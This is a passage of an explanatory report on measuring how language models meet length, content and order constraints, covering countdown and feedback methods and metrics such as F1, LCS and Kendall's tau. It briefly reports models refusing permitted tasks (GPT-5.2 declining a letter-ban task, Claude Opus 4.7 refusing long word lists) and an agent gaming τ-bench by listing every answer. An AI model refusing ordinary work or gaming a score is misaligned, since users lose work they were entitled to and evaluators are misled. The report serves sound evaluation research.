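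Xie and Lee found that models miscount even much shorter texts. They showed eleven models a single sentence and asked how many tokens it contained. For Chinese sentences, average accuracy fell from 99% with one character to 60% with five and 10% with ten. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because the question asked for tokens but the answers were scored against the number of characters (or, in English, words). A model could reasonably have taken "tokens" literally.

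Counting is also a separate skill from planning how to use the available words. Yuan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation*, split the task of writing to a set length into four skills and measured the error in each:

- **Identifying** words. The model labels every word in a text with a running number, and the error is the gap between its final number and the true count.
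- **Counting** them. The model gives a running total only every few words, and the error is whatever this adds to the identifying error.
- **Planning.** The model assigns a number of words to each part of its answer, and the error is the gap between the sum of those numbers and the target.
- **Aligning.** The error is the gap between the target and the length the model believes it has written, which is large if the model stops when its own count is still far from the target.

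Suppose the shop's model plans 12 words for each of the five steps in its reply. That adds up to 60, so its planning error is zero. If it then writes 15 words for each step but counts them as 12, the reply has 75 words, and the whole error comes from miscounting.

In four models of 2024, including GPT-4o, counting caused the largest share of the error, followed by identifying, aligning and planning. To work out the shares, Yuan and colleagues divided the total error in proportion to the four separate errors:

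share of one skill = (error in that skill / sum of the four errors) × total length error

If the errors in identifying, counting, planning and aligning were 4%, 10%, 1% and 5%, and the final texts missed their targets by 16%, counting would account for 10/20 of the miss, or 8 percentage points. This method is rough because it assumes that the errors add up. A model that undercounts its words but stops too soon could make two large errors that cancel out.

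A further experiment is more convincing because it changed only whether the model or a program counted the words. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answered questions at a set length, with running word counts inserted into the text as it wrote. When the model supplied the counts, it missed the target by 15.5% with a count after every word and by 34.6% with a count after every 16 words. When a program supplied them, the misses fell to 4.8% and 4.9%. Correct counts removed most of the error, so the model must have been able to adjust its length when it had an accurate count.

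Reasoning models can count words in their thinking before they answer. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted a reply, counted its words and revised it, which helped somewhat with short targets but not with long ones. Across their wider results, thinking raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score from 55.4 to 61.3 and made almost no difference to Qwen3-32B, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's score fell from 48.4 to 44.0. In MA-Bench, Gemini 3.8 Flash exceeded the length cap in all 30 briefs at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and its briefs got longer as the effort rose.

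Miscounting explains missed upper limits less fully than missed exact targets, because a model that counts badly can still obey a limit by aiming low. GPT-6 Astra's longest brief under the cap was almost 500 words short of it, so even a fairly large counting error wouldn't have put it over the limit. Gemini 3.8 Flash's shortest brief was 44% over. The model may have badly misjudged the brief's length, or the demand for thoroughness may have outweighed the limit. The models weren't asked how long they thought their briefs were, so the study's results can't distinguish between these explanations.

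### Countdown markers

One remedy makes the model count in plain sight. Xie and Lee call it CAPEL, short for Countdown-Aided Prompting for Exact Length, and it needs only a longer prompt. For a target of five words, it works like this:

1. The prompt states the target and the rules, with a short example.
2. The model writes the marker `<5>` and one word, then `<4>` and one word, and so on down to `<1>`.
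3. After the last word, it writes `<0>` and stops.
4. A program deletes the markers.

The raw output might be:

`<5>We <4>refund <3>kettles <2>that <1>leak. <0>`

The model reads the last number and subtracts one, so it no longer has to estimate how much it has written. The countdown goes down after every word because, with a marker only every ten words, the model would have to count the words in between, which it does badly. The disadvantage is that a marker for every word makes the raw output much longer than the text the user receives.

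When asked for English passages of 1 to 1,000 words on any topic, GPT-4.1 hit the exact length 1.9% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 94.2% with the countdown. On the exact targets in LIFEBench, which go up to 8,192 words, the countdown raised its exact-match rate from 4.5% to 39.1% and its Length Score from 62.9 to 85.9.

But the countdown can make the answers worse. Xie and Lee also used 175 more varied requests and had another model, o4-mini, judge the quality of those answers. Besides the countdown, they tried two other approaches with GPT-4.1. In one, the model wrote a free draft, then rewrote it with the countdown in the same reply. In the other, it made up to 15 attempts in one conversation.

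| GPT-4.1, 175 requests | Exact length | Judged quality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 9.7% | 4.84 |
| Countdown | 74.9% | 4.06 |
| Draft, then countdown | 66.9% | 5.33 |
| Repeated attempts, about 8 on average | 67.4% | 5.78 |

According to the paper's abstract, the countdown produces exact matches more than 95% of the time on this test and preserves quality, but the paper's detailed results, given here, support neither claim. For most users, the draft followed by a countdown looks like the better choice. Although it is eight points less accurate, the judge preferred its answers even to those from the ordinary prompt. Repeated attempts did slightly better still, but they need several times as many model calls.

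Some models handle the countdown badly. With it, Qwen3-8B's exact matches on the same requests rose from 2.3% to 40.6%, but its average miss grew from 23 words to 464. GPT-4o-mini tended to end its text too early on the longest LIFEBench targets. According to Xie and Lee, 87% of the countdown's failures on LIFEBench missed by a single word because the model ran a marker and its word together. Such misses are too small to explain the average deviations of 6% to 57%, depending on the model, so the rarer failures must have been very large.

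### Length feedback

The other remedy takes the counting away from the model. In January 2026, Xiao and colleagues described a method in which a program counts the text as the model writes it:

1. The prompt explains that a tool will report the length so far, and what its reports look like.
2. The model starts writing.
3. At the end of each sentence, the program pauses the model, counts the text and inserts a short note with the total.
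4. The model continues, with the note now part of the text it can see.

In the shop's case, the model might begin, "We are sorry your kettle arrived cracked. What is your order number?" The program would report 7 words after the first sentence and 12 after the second, leaving 48 for the three remaining steps. The model can still miss by part of a sentence, because it gets no new count mid-sentence and nothing forces it to stop at 60.

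Xiao and colleagues tested the method on GovReport, a collection of US government reports. They did no extra training and asked for summaries of 100 to 400 words. With an ordinary prompt, Qwen3-8B came within 10 words of the target 6% of the time. With feedback, it did so 47.5% of the time, and its average miss fell from 61 words to 21. Another model rated the quality of the summaries almost the same, at 4.95 out of 5 without feedback and 4.93 with it. When the target was a number of sentences, exact matches rose from 36% to 79%, probably because the model gets a new count after every sentence.

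The notes come only between sentences because interruptions can damage the writing. Yuan and colleagues had earlier built MarkerGen, which inserts counts inside sentences too. It places them after half of the target length, then after half of what remains, and so on. For a 200-word text they fall after 100, 150 and 175 words, so the model can concentrate on content at first and gets more frequent counts near the end. MarkerGen also has the model plan the answer, write it without a strict limit, and then rewrite it with the counts. Across several tasks and five models, the method reduced the average miss from 18.3% to 5.6%.

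Xiao and colleagues compared the two methods on GovReport and found that theirs gave better summaries and used about a fifth as many tokens. They had to write their own version of MarkerGen for the comparison, which may partly explain its weaker results. With LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, MarkerGen came within 10 words of the target length more often than their method did (54.5% against 43.2%), but its summaries scored much lower for judged quality (3.54 against 4.72).

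Feedback between sentences can also make answers worse. On ELI5, a set of questions that call for long explanations, it lowered the judged quality of Qwen3-8B's answers from 8.06 to 7.50 out of 10 when the target was in words. Xiao and colleagues found that the model sometimes reached the right length by giving a worse answer. After they trained it on about 10,000 examples containing such feedback, quality rose to 8.07, and 54% of the answers were within 10 words of the target, compared with 15% for the original model without feedback.

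Both feedback methods pause the model and add text to its unfinished output, so they require control over the program that runs it. Companies could build this into their own products, although Xiao and colleagues warn that the pauses may slow down a system that serves many users at once. Someone who can only send prompts to a closed model has to rely on the countdown, or count the words in each reply and ask for another attempt.

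## How do evaluators check that the required elements are present and nothing else is?

Evaluators compare a list of the elements the instruction requires with a list of the elements the output contains. Recall, also called coverage, is the share of required elements that appear in the output. Precision is the share of elements in the output that the instruction required. Both figures depend on how the evaluator divides the text into elements and decides which ones match.

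### Recall, precision and F1

Suppose the shop's model apologises (A), asks for the order number (B) and gives the deadline (D), then adds a sales pitch for a new kettle. It never explains the refund rule or offers the phone line. The reply has three of the five required steps, and three of its four elements are required ones:

- recall = 3/5 = 0.60
- precision = 3/4 = 0.75

F1 combines the two figures as their harmonic mean:

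F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 = 2/3

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. If a reply contained all five required steps and 45 other elements, its recall would be 1 and its precision 0.1. The ordinary average would be 0.55, but F1 would be 0.18.

Precision or recall alone is easy to game. A reply that only apologises has perfect precision, and one that lists everything has perfect recall. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, an audit of tests for AI agents, found that an agent could pass τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, by listing every possible answer. None of the three figures measures the order of the steps, so evaluators need separate measures for that.

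### Deciding what matches

Before anyone can count the steps, something has to decide that a passage in the reply is step A. Every method of doing so can accept a passage it should reject (a false match) or reject one it should accept (a missed match):

| Method of finding the apology | Possible false match | Possible missed match |
|---|---|---|
| Exact string "apologise" | "I am not going to apologise" | "We apologize for the damage" |
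| Lemma (dictionary form) "apologise" | "The courier has apologised to us" | "Please accept our apologies" |
| Trained classifier | "You must be sorry you bought it" | "This one is on us" |
| Model judge | "We understand your frustration" | "Sorry!", if the judge expects the reply to name the damage |

Searching for an exact string ignores context, so UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* includes a check for whether benchmarks that search for strings can handle negation. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* reports an example of the problem from a test that banned a letter of the alphabet. GPT-5.2 failed 493 times, but in 443 of these cases it had declined the task as infeasible, and the checker found the letter in its explanation. Refusals are still failures, but the checker was meant to detect real attempts that used the letter. Those made up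 only 50 of GPT-5.2's failures, compared with 566 of DeepSeek V4 Pro's 628.

Checking for required words raises the same difficulty. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026), nine models translated Mandarin sentences, and a program searched each response, including any notes below the translation, for an accepted English rendering of one Mandarin word. It found one in 85.6% of responses when the prompt gave no rule for the word, and in 98.8% when the prompt specified the usual meaning. Some responses without a match may have used a good synonym that wasn't on the list, so the rise doesn't show that the translations improved by that much.

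Reducing words to their lemmas avoids some missed matches. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Controllable Generation under Diversified Instructions* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lemmatizes both the keywords and the output and ignores capitalization, so "Refunds" satisfies a request for "refund".

Word lists don't capture topic or sentiment well, so evaluators use trained classifiers, which are models that learn from labelled examples to sort texts into categories. Human graders agreed with the topic classifier on 98.5% of replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo and with the sentiment classifier on 94.5%. When a reply had to have both the right topic and the right sentiment, agreement fell to 89.5%, because an error in either classifier can make the combined result wrong. The 98.5% is less impressive than it looks because the classifier passed about 95% of that model's replies in the main topic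 test. A program that accepted every reply would have agreed with the humans nearly as often.

Model judges can recognise an apology in almost any wording, but their strictness depends on their instructions. *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026) uses a judge to check whether an agent's retrieved memories contain the needed facts. The judge must reject loose paraphrases and any passage that omits a key name, number or date. *Omni Demand Understanding* (2026), which tests whether models can infer what a user wants, instructs its judge to accept more general wording and overlook missing details. If the required element is "30 days from purchase" and the reply gives "about a month", the first judge should fail it and the second would probably pass it.

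A judge can also be stricter than people. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) used a judge to check how many key points about a chess move appeared in a model's commentary. Over 25 positions, the judge found an average recall of 0.33, while two human experts found 0.41 and 0.47. Its scores still correlated with theirs (0.73 and 0.75, against 0.84 between the two experts), so it was better at ranking commentaries than at measuring their coverage. Goldstein and colleagues' judge was too lenient, accepting most of the replies that humans had failed.

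### Cutting a reply into elements

The user supplies the list of required elements, but to compute precision the evaluator must also list every element in the reply. Precision therefore depends on how the evaluator divides the text. Suppose the sales pitch reads, "Our new kettles are 20% off. They boil in a minute. Delivery is free this week." If the pitch counts as one element, the reply's precision is 3/4. If it counts as three, precision falls to 3/6 and F1 falls from 0.67 to 0.55. Recall is 3/5 in both cases.

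*PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written peer reviews, shows how much elements can vary in size. GPT-5 listed an average of 10.2 weaknesses per paper, compared with 5.6 for human reviewers, partly because it split single human observations into several smaller ones. Its recall was 0.93 and its precision 0.76. If GPT-5 splits a human criticism of "small and biased samples" into two points, both can match the human point and count towards precision, while the same criticism made in one sentence would count once.

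Repetition causes a similar problem. Suppose the shop's model apologises three times, asks for the order number, gives the deadline and adds a one-element sales pitch. Its recall is 3/5, but its precision depends on the rule for repeats:

| Rule for repeated elements | Precision |
|---|---|
| Every apology counts as correct | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| The three apologies count as one element | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Only one apology is correct, and the others are extras | 3/6 = 0.50 |

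*The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026), which compares model-written grading checklists with reference checklists, uses the first rule. Its formula counts an item as correct if it matches any reference item, even one that another item has already matched. A model could therefore raise its precision by including several rewordings of an item that matches.

The second rule counts kinds of element and the other two count instances. The right choice depends on the instruction. IFEval has one constraint for including a keyword and another for using it a certain number of times. An example of the second, which appears in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), is to use "replied" at least twice in a fairy tale. A tale that has the word once would pass a count of kinds but fail the instruction. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* requires a keyword exactly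 once, so a second use is a fault even though it adds no new kind of element. According to *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o did nearly as well at using keywords the required number of times (96%) as at including them (98%) when each was its only constraint.

### Keywords in citations and conversations

Gu and Hahnloser (2022), in *Controllable Citation Sentence Generation with Language Models*, gave models one or two key phrases to include in a sentence citing a scientific paper. Their Keyword Recall metric gives credit for part of a phrase. It finds the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both the key phrases and the sentence, even with gaps between them, and divides its length by the number of words in the key phrases.

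Partial credit is useful when a sentence changes a long phrase slightly, but it can reward a sentence with the wrong meaning. One of their examples has the keywords "L1" and "sparse parameters" and the possible output "L1 optimization leads to dense parameters after training." This output contains two of the three required words, so it scores 2/3 even though it says the opposite of what the user wanted. A correct sentence that mentioned sparse parameters before L1 would also score 2/3, because the metric joins the keywords into one string, which makes their order matter.

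In a revised version of the paper, which tests models from 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a Keyword Recall of 0.842 and a specially trained Galactica model had 0.833. People who compared 105 pairs of sentences from the two models had no preference on keywords in 68% of cases, which is consistent with the small difference in recall.

In *Long-term Control for Dialogue Generation*, Ramakrishnan, Narangodage and colleagues (2022) wanted a simulated customer to use a set of control words over the course of a conversation. The obvious metric is recall, the share of those words that the model uses by the end of the conversation. They compare word stems, so different forms of a word can match. But a model can score well on recall by putting all the words in its first message.

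They therefore also compared each message with what the human customer had said at the same point. A control word counts as correct only if the human used it in that message too. Precision divides the number of correct words by the number of control words the model used, and recall divides it by the number the human used. CGMH, a method that tends to pack the words in early, produced 90% of the control words but had an F1 of only 0.17. Their own method with the highest F1, 0.41, produced 74% of the words.

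Under such a score, using the right word one message late lowers both a model's precision and its recall, even if the conversation reads perfectly well. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest allowing a window of a few messages. They also pool the counts from all messages before dividing, whereas *The Coverage Selection Gap* computes a score for each task and averages the scores. If a model includes the only required element for one prompt and one of nine for another, the average recall is 0.56 and the pooled recall is 0.20.

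### How newer models score

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 given words. When given all 500, even the best model included only 68% of them. Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI, reran the test in May 2026 and described the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Newer models included 100% of the words when given 500, and GPT-5.5 included about 99% when given 5,000. The checker accepts only the exact word, so "customers" doesn't count as "customer". The scores measure only recall, the share of listed words that appear, which makes sense here because a report needs many words that aren't on the list.

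For elements that carry meaning, the results are less flattering. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, gave models data from Formula 1 motor races and asked them to explain decisions such as when a driver stopped for new tyres. A program derived the facts that a good explanation should contain, such as the lap of the stop and the driver's finishing position. A language model then cut each explanation into claims, and a program checked them against the data. These are the results in Portuguese:

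| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grok-4.3 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 11.7 |

Precision is the share of claims that the data support, so a true but unnecessary claim counts as correct. Grok-4.3 narrowly ranks first on precision and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranks last, but on F1 Claude is first and grok-4.3 is last. The other four models are too close to grok-4.3 for the exact ranking to mean much, but Claude's lead in recall is large. In English, grok-4.3 had the highest recall (0.84) and the highest F1 (0.86), so it doesn't always omit facts.

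The prompt behind these figures asked for an explanation and didn't list the facts to include, so the scores measure how informative the models were more than how well they obeyed. A second test, in English with five of the models, comes closer to testing an output constraint because its prompt asked for every fact the data supported and named the kinds to cover. Mean recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47. Two models improved, but grok-4.3 fell from 0.84 to 0.27. That drop is surprising given that the prompt asked for more facts, and part of it may come from the scoring. Santillana reports that in some runs the step that extracts claims failed without warning and recorded zeros, which reversed a ranking until a rerun corrected it.

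The extraction step also limits what precision can detect, because it extracts only certain types of claim. In one case, a model invented a driver's name and a battle for the championship, neither of which was in its input data. Neither claim belonged to any of those types, so the program gave the answer perfect precision. Similarly, a checker that looks only for steps A to E would miss the shop's sales pitch.

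### Responses that drop out of the score

A score can also rise because of what the evaluator leaves out of the denominator. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *ChatSOP*, built dialogue agents that follow a standard operating procedure, such as checking a customer's identity before activating a credit card. In their human evaluation, graders first decided whether the content of each response came from the procedure, and then whether the response followed the procedure correctly:

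controllability accuracy = correct responses drawn from the procedure / all responses drawn from the procedure

Suppose a test has ten points at which the shop's agent should carry out a step. Agent X takes the right step at nine and a wrong step at one, so its controllability accuracy is 90%. Agent Y takes the right step at four and makes small talk at the other six. The metric counts only steps that come from the procedure, so it excludes the small talk and Y scores 4/4, or 100%. Over all ten points, Y was right 40% of the time, compared with 90% for X.

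Small talk counts towards a separate "proactivity accuracy", the share of off-procedure responses that answer the user correctly and move the conversation towards its goal. The split makes sense because customers ask things that no procedure covers, and a helpful answer shouldn't count as a violation. But controllability accuracy means little unless the reader also knows how many responses it covers. ChatSOP also reports stricter automatic scores. The best GPT-4o agent chose the right action in 86% of turns, but it got every turn right in only 46% of conversations.

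The same thing happens in other evaluations. Ramakrishnan and colleagues asked human raters whether a model used control words appropriately when it used them at all. A model given the words only in its prompt scored 4.98 out of 5, although it produced only 23% of them. In Arize's test, Claude Opus 4.7 often refused long word lists outright. Arize retried those requests and scored the eventual answers, but it counted GPT-5.5's half-finished reports against that model. Santillana left out 71 of the 207 English test cases for grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 because the hosting platform's content filter had blocked them. That is fair to the two models, but their English scores rest on fewer cases than their rivals' scores.

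### When extra elements are a fault

The shop's instruction requires five steps and doesn't forbid a sixth. Scoring the reply's precision as 3/4 counts the sales pitch as an error, and "Have a good weekend" would count just as heavily. This is right if the instruction says "these five steps and nothing else", and reasonable if the reply must stay under 60 words, because every extra sentence uses up some of them. Otherwise, a low precision may only mean that the model added a polite remark.

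Extra elements can be an improvement. About a quarter of the weaknesses in GPT-5's peer reviews matched nothing in the human reviews, but some may have been real flaws that the humans missed. *PRAIB*'s precision can't distinguish those from invented ones. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) avoids the problem by telling the judge of coverage to penalise gaps but not off-topic extras, which it scores separately.

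When only some extras are harmful, an evaluator can list those. In *Controllable Text Generation with Language Constraints*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) gave models a topic and something to avoid, for example British citizens but no politicians. They report how often the text stays on topic, how often it breaks the ban, and how often it stays on topic without breaking the ban. A sentence about George Orwell can mention anything except a politician and still pass.

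To find violations, their checker searches for names from two public databases, which they acknowledge can't include every relevant entity, so it would miss a politician who isn't listed. A missed match lowers a model's score when the element is required and raises it when the element is forbidden. If the shop banned sales pitches and searched for them with a list of phrases such as "special offer", a model could pitch kettles in other words and still have a measured violation rate of zero.

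## How is the order of a plan scored?

Recall and precision ignore order, so evaluators score it separately by comparing the sequence of steps in the output with the plan. For the helpful reply to the owner of the cracked kettle, they compare CDBA with ABCDE. Evaluators can compare the two sequences in several ways, which differ in how heavily they penalize each kind of mistake.

### Comparing a sequence with the plan

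- **Exact match** is 1 if the sequences are identical and 0 otherwise.
- **Position accuracy** is the share of the plan's positions that hold the right step.
- **Strict subsequence** is 1 if deleting steps from one of the sequences is enough to produce the other, and 0 otherwise. It allows gaps but no reordering.
- **LCS score** is the length of the longest common subsequence divided by the number of steps in the plan.
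- **Kendall's tau** takes every pair of steps, subtracts the pairs in the wrong order from the pairs in the right order, and divides by the number of pairs.
- **Edit distance** is the smallest number of changes that turn the output into the plan. The ordinary version, Levenshtein distance, allows inserting, deleting or replacing a step. Damerau-Levenshtein distance also allows swapping two neighbours.

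This table applies them to six outputs, where X is a step that isn't in the plan:

| Output | Exact match | Position accuracy | Strict subsequence | LCS score | Tau | Edits without swaps | Edits with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCDE | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| BACDE | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2 | 1 |
| EABCD | 0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| ABCD | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 (four steps) | 1 | 1 |
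| ABXCDE | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| EDCBA | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | −1.0 | 4 | 4 |

BACDE and EABCD have the same LCS score because moving one step restores the plan in each case. Tau also depends on how far that step has to move, because the number of wrong pairs equals the number of swaps of neighbouring steps needed to restore the plan. BACDE needs one swap, so its tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. EABCD needs four, so its tau is (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2.

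Whether EABCD is the worse output depends on the plan. If the shop's model opens with the phone line, the reply is a little odd but harmless. If E were "close the customer's account", doing it first could cause serious harm. None of these metrics gives one pair of steps more weight than another.

Position accuracy falls sharply when an error shifts the later steps. EABCD scores zero, although four of its steps are in the right order relative to each other. Leaving out step E lowers the score by only 0.2, but leaving out step A gives BCDE, which also scores zero.

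The strict subsequence test has the opposite weakness of ignoring missing steps. ABCD passes without the phone line, and a reply that only apologised would pass too. Tau has the same problem if the evaluator counts only the steps that are present. Keeping all ten pairs in the denominator lowers ABCD's tau to 6/10.

LCS scores look high even for bad orders. The fully reversed order EDCBA still gets 0.2, because any single step counts as a common subsequence. Random orders of five steps have an average LCS score of 0.56, compared with an average tau of zero. Tau also converts easily to the share of pairs in the right order, which is (tau + 1)/2, so a tau of 0.8 means 90% and 0.2 means 60%.

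Edit distance doesn't distinguish errors of order from errors of content. If the plan is ABCDE, a reply that reverses it (EDCBA) takes four edits to repair, and so does a reply with step C in the middle and sales pitches in place of the other four steps. Allowing swaps as edits changes the score mainly when neighbouring steps have changed places, as in BACDE.

The right choice depends on what the evaluator needs to know:

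| Purpose | Suitable metric |
|---|---|
| Another program needs exactly these steps | Exact match |
| Each step belongs in a numbered slot | Position accuracy |
| Every step must occur in order, but extras are harmless | Subsequence test that requires the whole plan |
| Estimating how many steps are out of place | LCS score |
| Measuring how badly the order is scrambled | Tau, reported with recall |
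| Estimating how much correction the whole output needs | Edit distance |

### Order scores in data-to-text generation

Researchers were scoring order in data-to-text generation, where a system turns a table or database into prose, well before chatbots became common. In *Data-to-text Generation with Variational Sequential Planning*, Puduppully, Fu and Lapata (2022) generated reports of baseball and basketball games from match statistics. To score a report, a program lists the facts in it, such as how many points a player scored, and the facts in a journalist's report. The content ordering score is one minus the normalised Damerau-Levenshtein distance between the two lists, so higher is better.

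This score falls when the content differs from the plan, even if the order is correct. Suppose the shop's model takes steps A to E in order and then adds five sales pitches. Removing the pitches takes five deletions. Dividing five by ten, the length of the longer list, gives a distance of 0.5, so the ordering score is also 0.5.

On the baseball reports, a simple template system scored 11.0% for content ordering and the new model scored 22.7%. The template's facts were almost always true, but only 21.6% of them appeared in the human report, compared with 43.3% for the new model. The ordering scores don't show how much of the gap between the two systems comes from order. Repetition also lowers the score, because Puduppully and colleagues count duplicate facts. In their German basketball reports, an earlier model that repeated the same facts several times scored 6.1%. The new model repeated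 only 7% of its facts and scored 21.2%.

The comparison also treats the human report's order as correct, although other orders may be just as good. A baseball report can reasonably begin with the best pitcher or with the best batter. In *AGGGEN*, Xu, Dušek and colleagues (2021) measured how much human writers agree on order. They took 100 sets of facts from WebNLG, a standard data-to-text collection, with three human texts for each set, and asked crowd workers to mark which facts each part of a text expressed. The average tau between texts about the same facts was only 0.25. Their system averaged 0.21 against the human texts, so it agreed with the writers nearly as well as they agreed with one another.

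A low score for matching the order of a human text may reflect a difference in taste. When a user specifies the order, a departure from it is an error, so the same metrics are much better evidence of whether the model follows the plan.

### Scores that leave out incomplete texts

The system in *Step-by-Step* (Moryossef, Goldberg and Dagan, 2019) received a prescribed order. Given the facts that John was born in London and works for IBM, a plan might use the order John, London, IBM, which could become "John, who was born in London, works for IBM." A separate planning program ranked the possible plans, and a neural network turned each one into text, sentence by sentence.

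They then checked two things. Did the sentence mention every person, place or thing in its plan? If it did, were they in the planned order? They ran this test on topics that had appeared in the training data and on topics that hadn't:

| Plans tested | Familiar topics: complete | Order kept, if complete | New topics: complete | Order kept, if complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan | 98.9% | 100% | 66.7% | 100% |
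| Top 1% of plans | 95.9% | 99.9% | 45.3% | 100% |
| Top 10% of plans | 93.6% | 100% | 41.3% | 100% |

Someone who read only the order columns would conclude that the system followed its plans almost perfectly. But those figures are conditional: they cover only the complete sentences. The unconditional figure is the share of all sentences that were both complete and in order:

share complete and in order = share complete × share in order among the complete

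For new topics this gives 66.7% with the best plans and 41.3% with the top 10%. The conditional score is still useful because it shows that the system's problem was leaving things out, and that it hardly ever rearranged a complete sentence. It doesn't show whether the incomplete sentences kept the remaining parts in order.

A sentence can be complete and follow the planned order but still be wrong. One sample output from Moryossef and colleagues is "Apollo 8 was a crew member on William Anders". If the plan put the mission before the astronaut, this sentence would pass the checks for completeness and order.

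An order score that counts missing steps as errors can make a model's ordering look worse than it is. *ComboBench* (2025) asked models to turn goals in virtual-reality games, such as taming a horse, into sequences of movements and button presses. Its order score is the number of steps that match the reference in the right order, divided by the number of steps in the reference. With five worked examples in the prompt, the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 0.236.

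Only 16% of that model's steps matched any reference step, so its low score probably came mostly from content. The paper instead attributes such low scores to trouble with temporal order and argues that the models did find the relevant steps, citing an alignment score of about 0.8. But the formula rescales that score between the lowest and highest values in the dataset, so 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of the steps matched.

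*ComboBench* also has a version of exact match, which requires the same number of steps as the reference and a close match in meaning at every position. Human participants passed it only 1.2% of the time, so it probably measures how closely an answer resembles the annotators' descriptions more than whether it would work in the game.

### Recovering an order

A model can also score badly on order because nobody told it the right one. In November 2025, Anika and Miah (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs' Reasoning Over Ordered Procedural Steps*, gave five models recipes of six to eight steps in shuffled order and asked for the original order. These are the results on 1,700 recipes, without worked examples in the prompt. The edit distance is divided by the number of steps, so lower is better:

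| Model | Position accuracy | LCS score | Tau | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

All four metrics rank the top three models the same way, but they differ on the last two. Llama does slightly better than Mistral on position accuracy and LCS score, and slightly worse on tau and edit distance. The metrics also give very different impressions of how well a model did. Llama put only a third of the steps in the right position, but its tau of 0.70 means that about 85% of pairs were in the right order. Its LCS score of 0.62 is not far above the average for random orders of seven steps, which is about 0.50.

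Longer recipes were harder. With three worked examples, GPT-4o-mini's position accuracy fell from 0.73 on six-step recipes to 0.56 on eight-step ones, while its LCS score fell only from 0.88 to 0.82.

This test measures reasoning about cooking, so it provides little evidence about obedience. A model that can't work out when to add the flour might still follow a numbered list perfectly. A model might also know the usual order but have trouble following an instruction to use an unusual one. The models tested are also small and old by the standards of late 2026.

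### Order scores as a training reward

An order score can also serve as a training reward, making a model more likely to produce outputs that score well. *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-Experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-Based Reward Mechanism* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, October 2025) used such a reward to train Thoth, a model that writes instructions for biology experiments. Thoth lists each step as one action with its objects and conditions, then writes the steps out in prose. The order score compares only the actions.

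They tried two versions of the score, the strict subsequence test and the graded LCS score. Suppose the reference is to harvest cells, lyse them (break them open), centrifuge the result and quantify it:

| Model's sequence | Strict score | Graded score |
|---|---|---|
| harvest, lyse, quantify | 1 | 0.75 |
| harvest, centrifuge, lyse, quantify | 0 | 0.75 |
| lyse, harvest, quantify, centrifuge | 0 | 0.50 |

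Sun and colleagues prefer the strict score because, they argue, laboratories can sometimes omit or repeat a step, whereas a protocol in the wrong order is invalid. This argument is only partly convincing, because skipping the centrifuge can ruin an experiment as thoroughly as using it too early, and some steps can be swapped without harm.

Their experiment is better evidence. They trained otherwise identical versions of the model with each score and tested both on about 600 questions:

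| Result on the test questions | Strict reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence identical to the reference | 25.5% | 20.8% |
| LCS measure | 75.3% | 71.8% |
| Right number of steps | 53.0% | 35.3% |

The strict reward produced better results even on the LCS measure, which resembles what the graded reward was training for. It also did better on both order measures in three further comparisons that combined the parts of the reward differently. This may be because adding a step can never lower the graded score. With the plan ABCDE, both ABCD and ABCDX have a graded score of 0.8, but ABCD passes the strict test and ABCDX fails it, because neither ABCDX nor the plan is a subsequence of the other.

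The strict test would be a poor reward by itself, since a plan with only one step passes it if that step is correct. Thoth's reward therefore also depends on the number of steps. For a five-step plan, the reward is multiplied by 0.87 if one step is missing, by 0.5 if two are missing, and by zero if three or more are missing. The same penalty applies to extra steps. Removing this penalty reduced the share of sequences identical to the reference from 25.5% to 6.8%.

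One of the paper's sample answers shows why the penalty for the number of steps is needed. The reference has four steps: wash, remove, incubate, wash. OpenAI's o1 wrote 19 steps, including several rounds of staining. The four actions appear among them in the right order, so the answer passes the strict test and gets a graded score of 1. The penalty then reduces the reward to zero.

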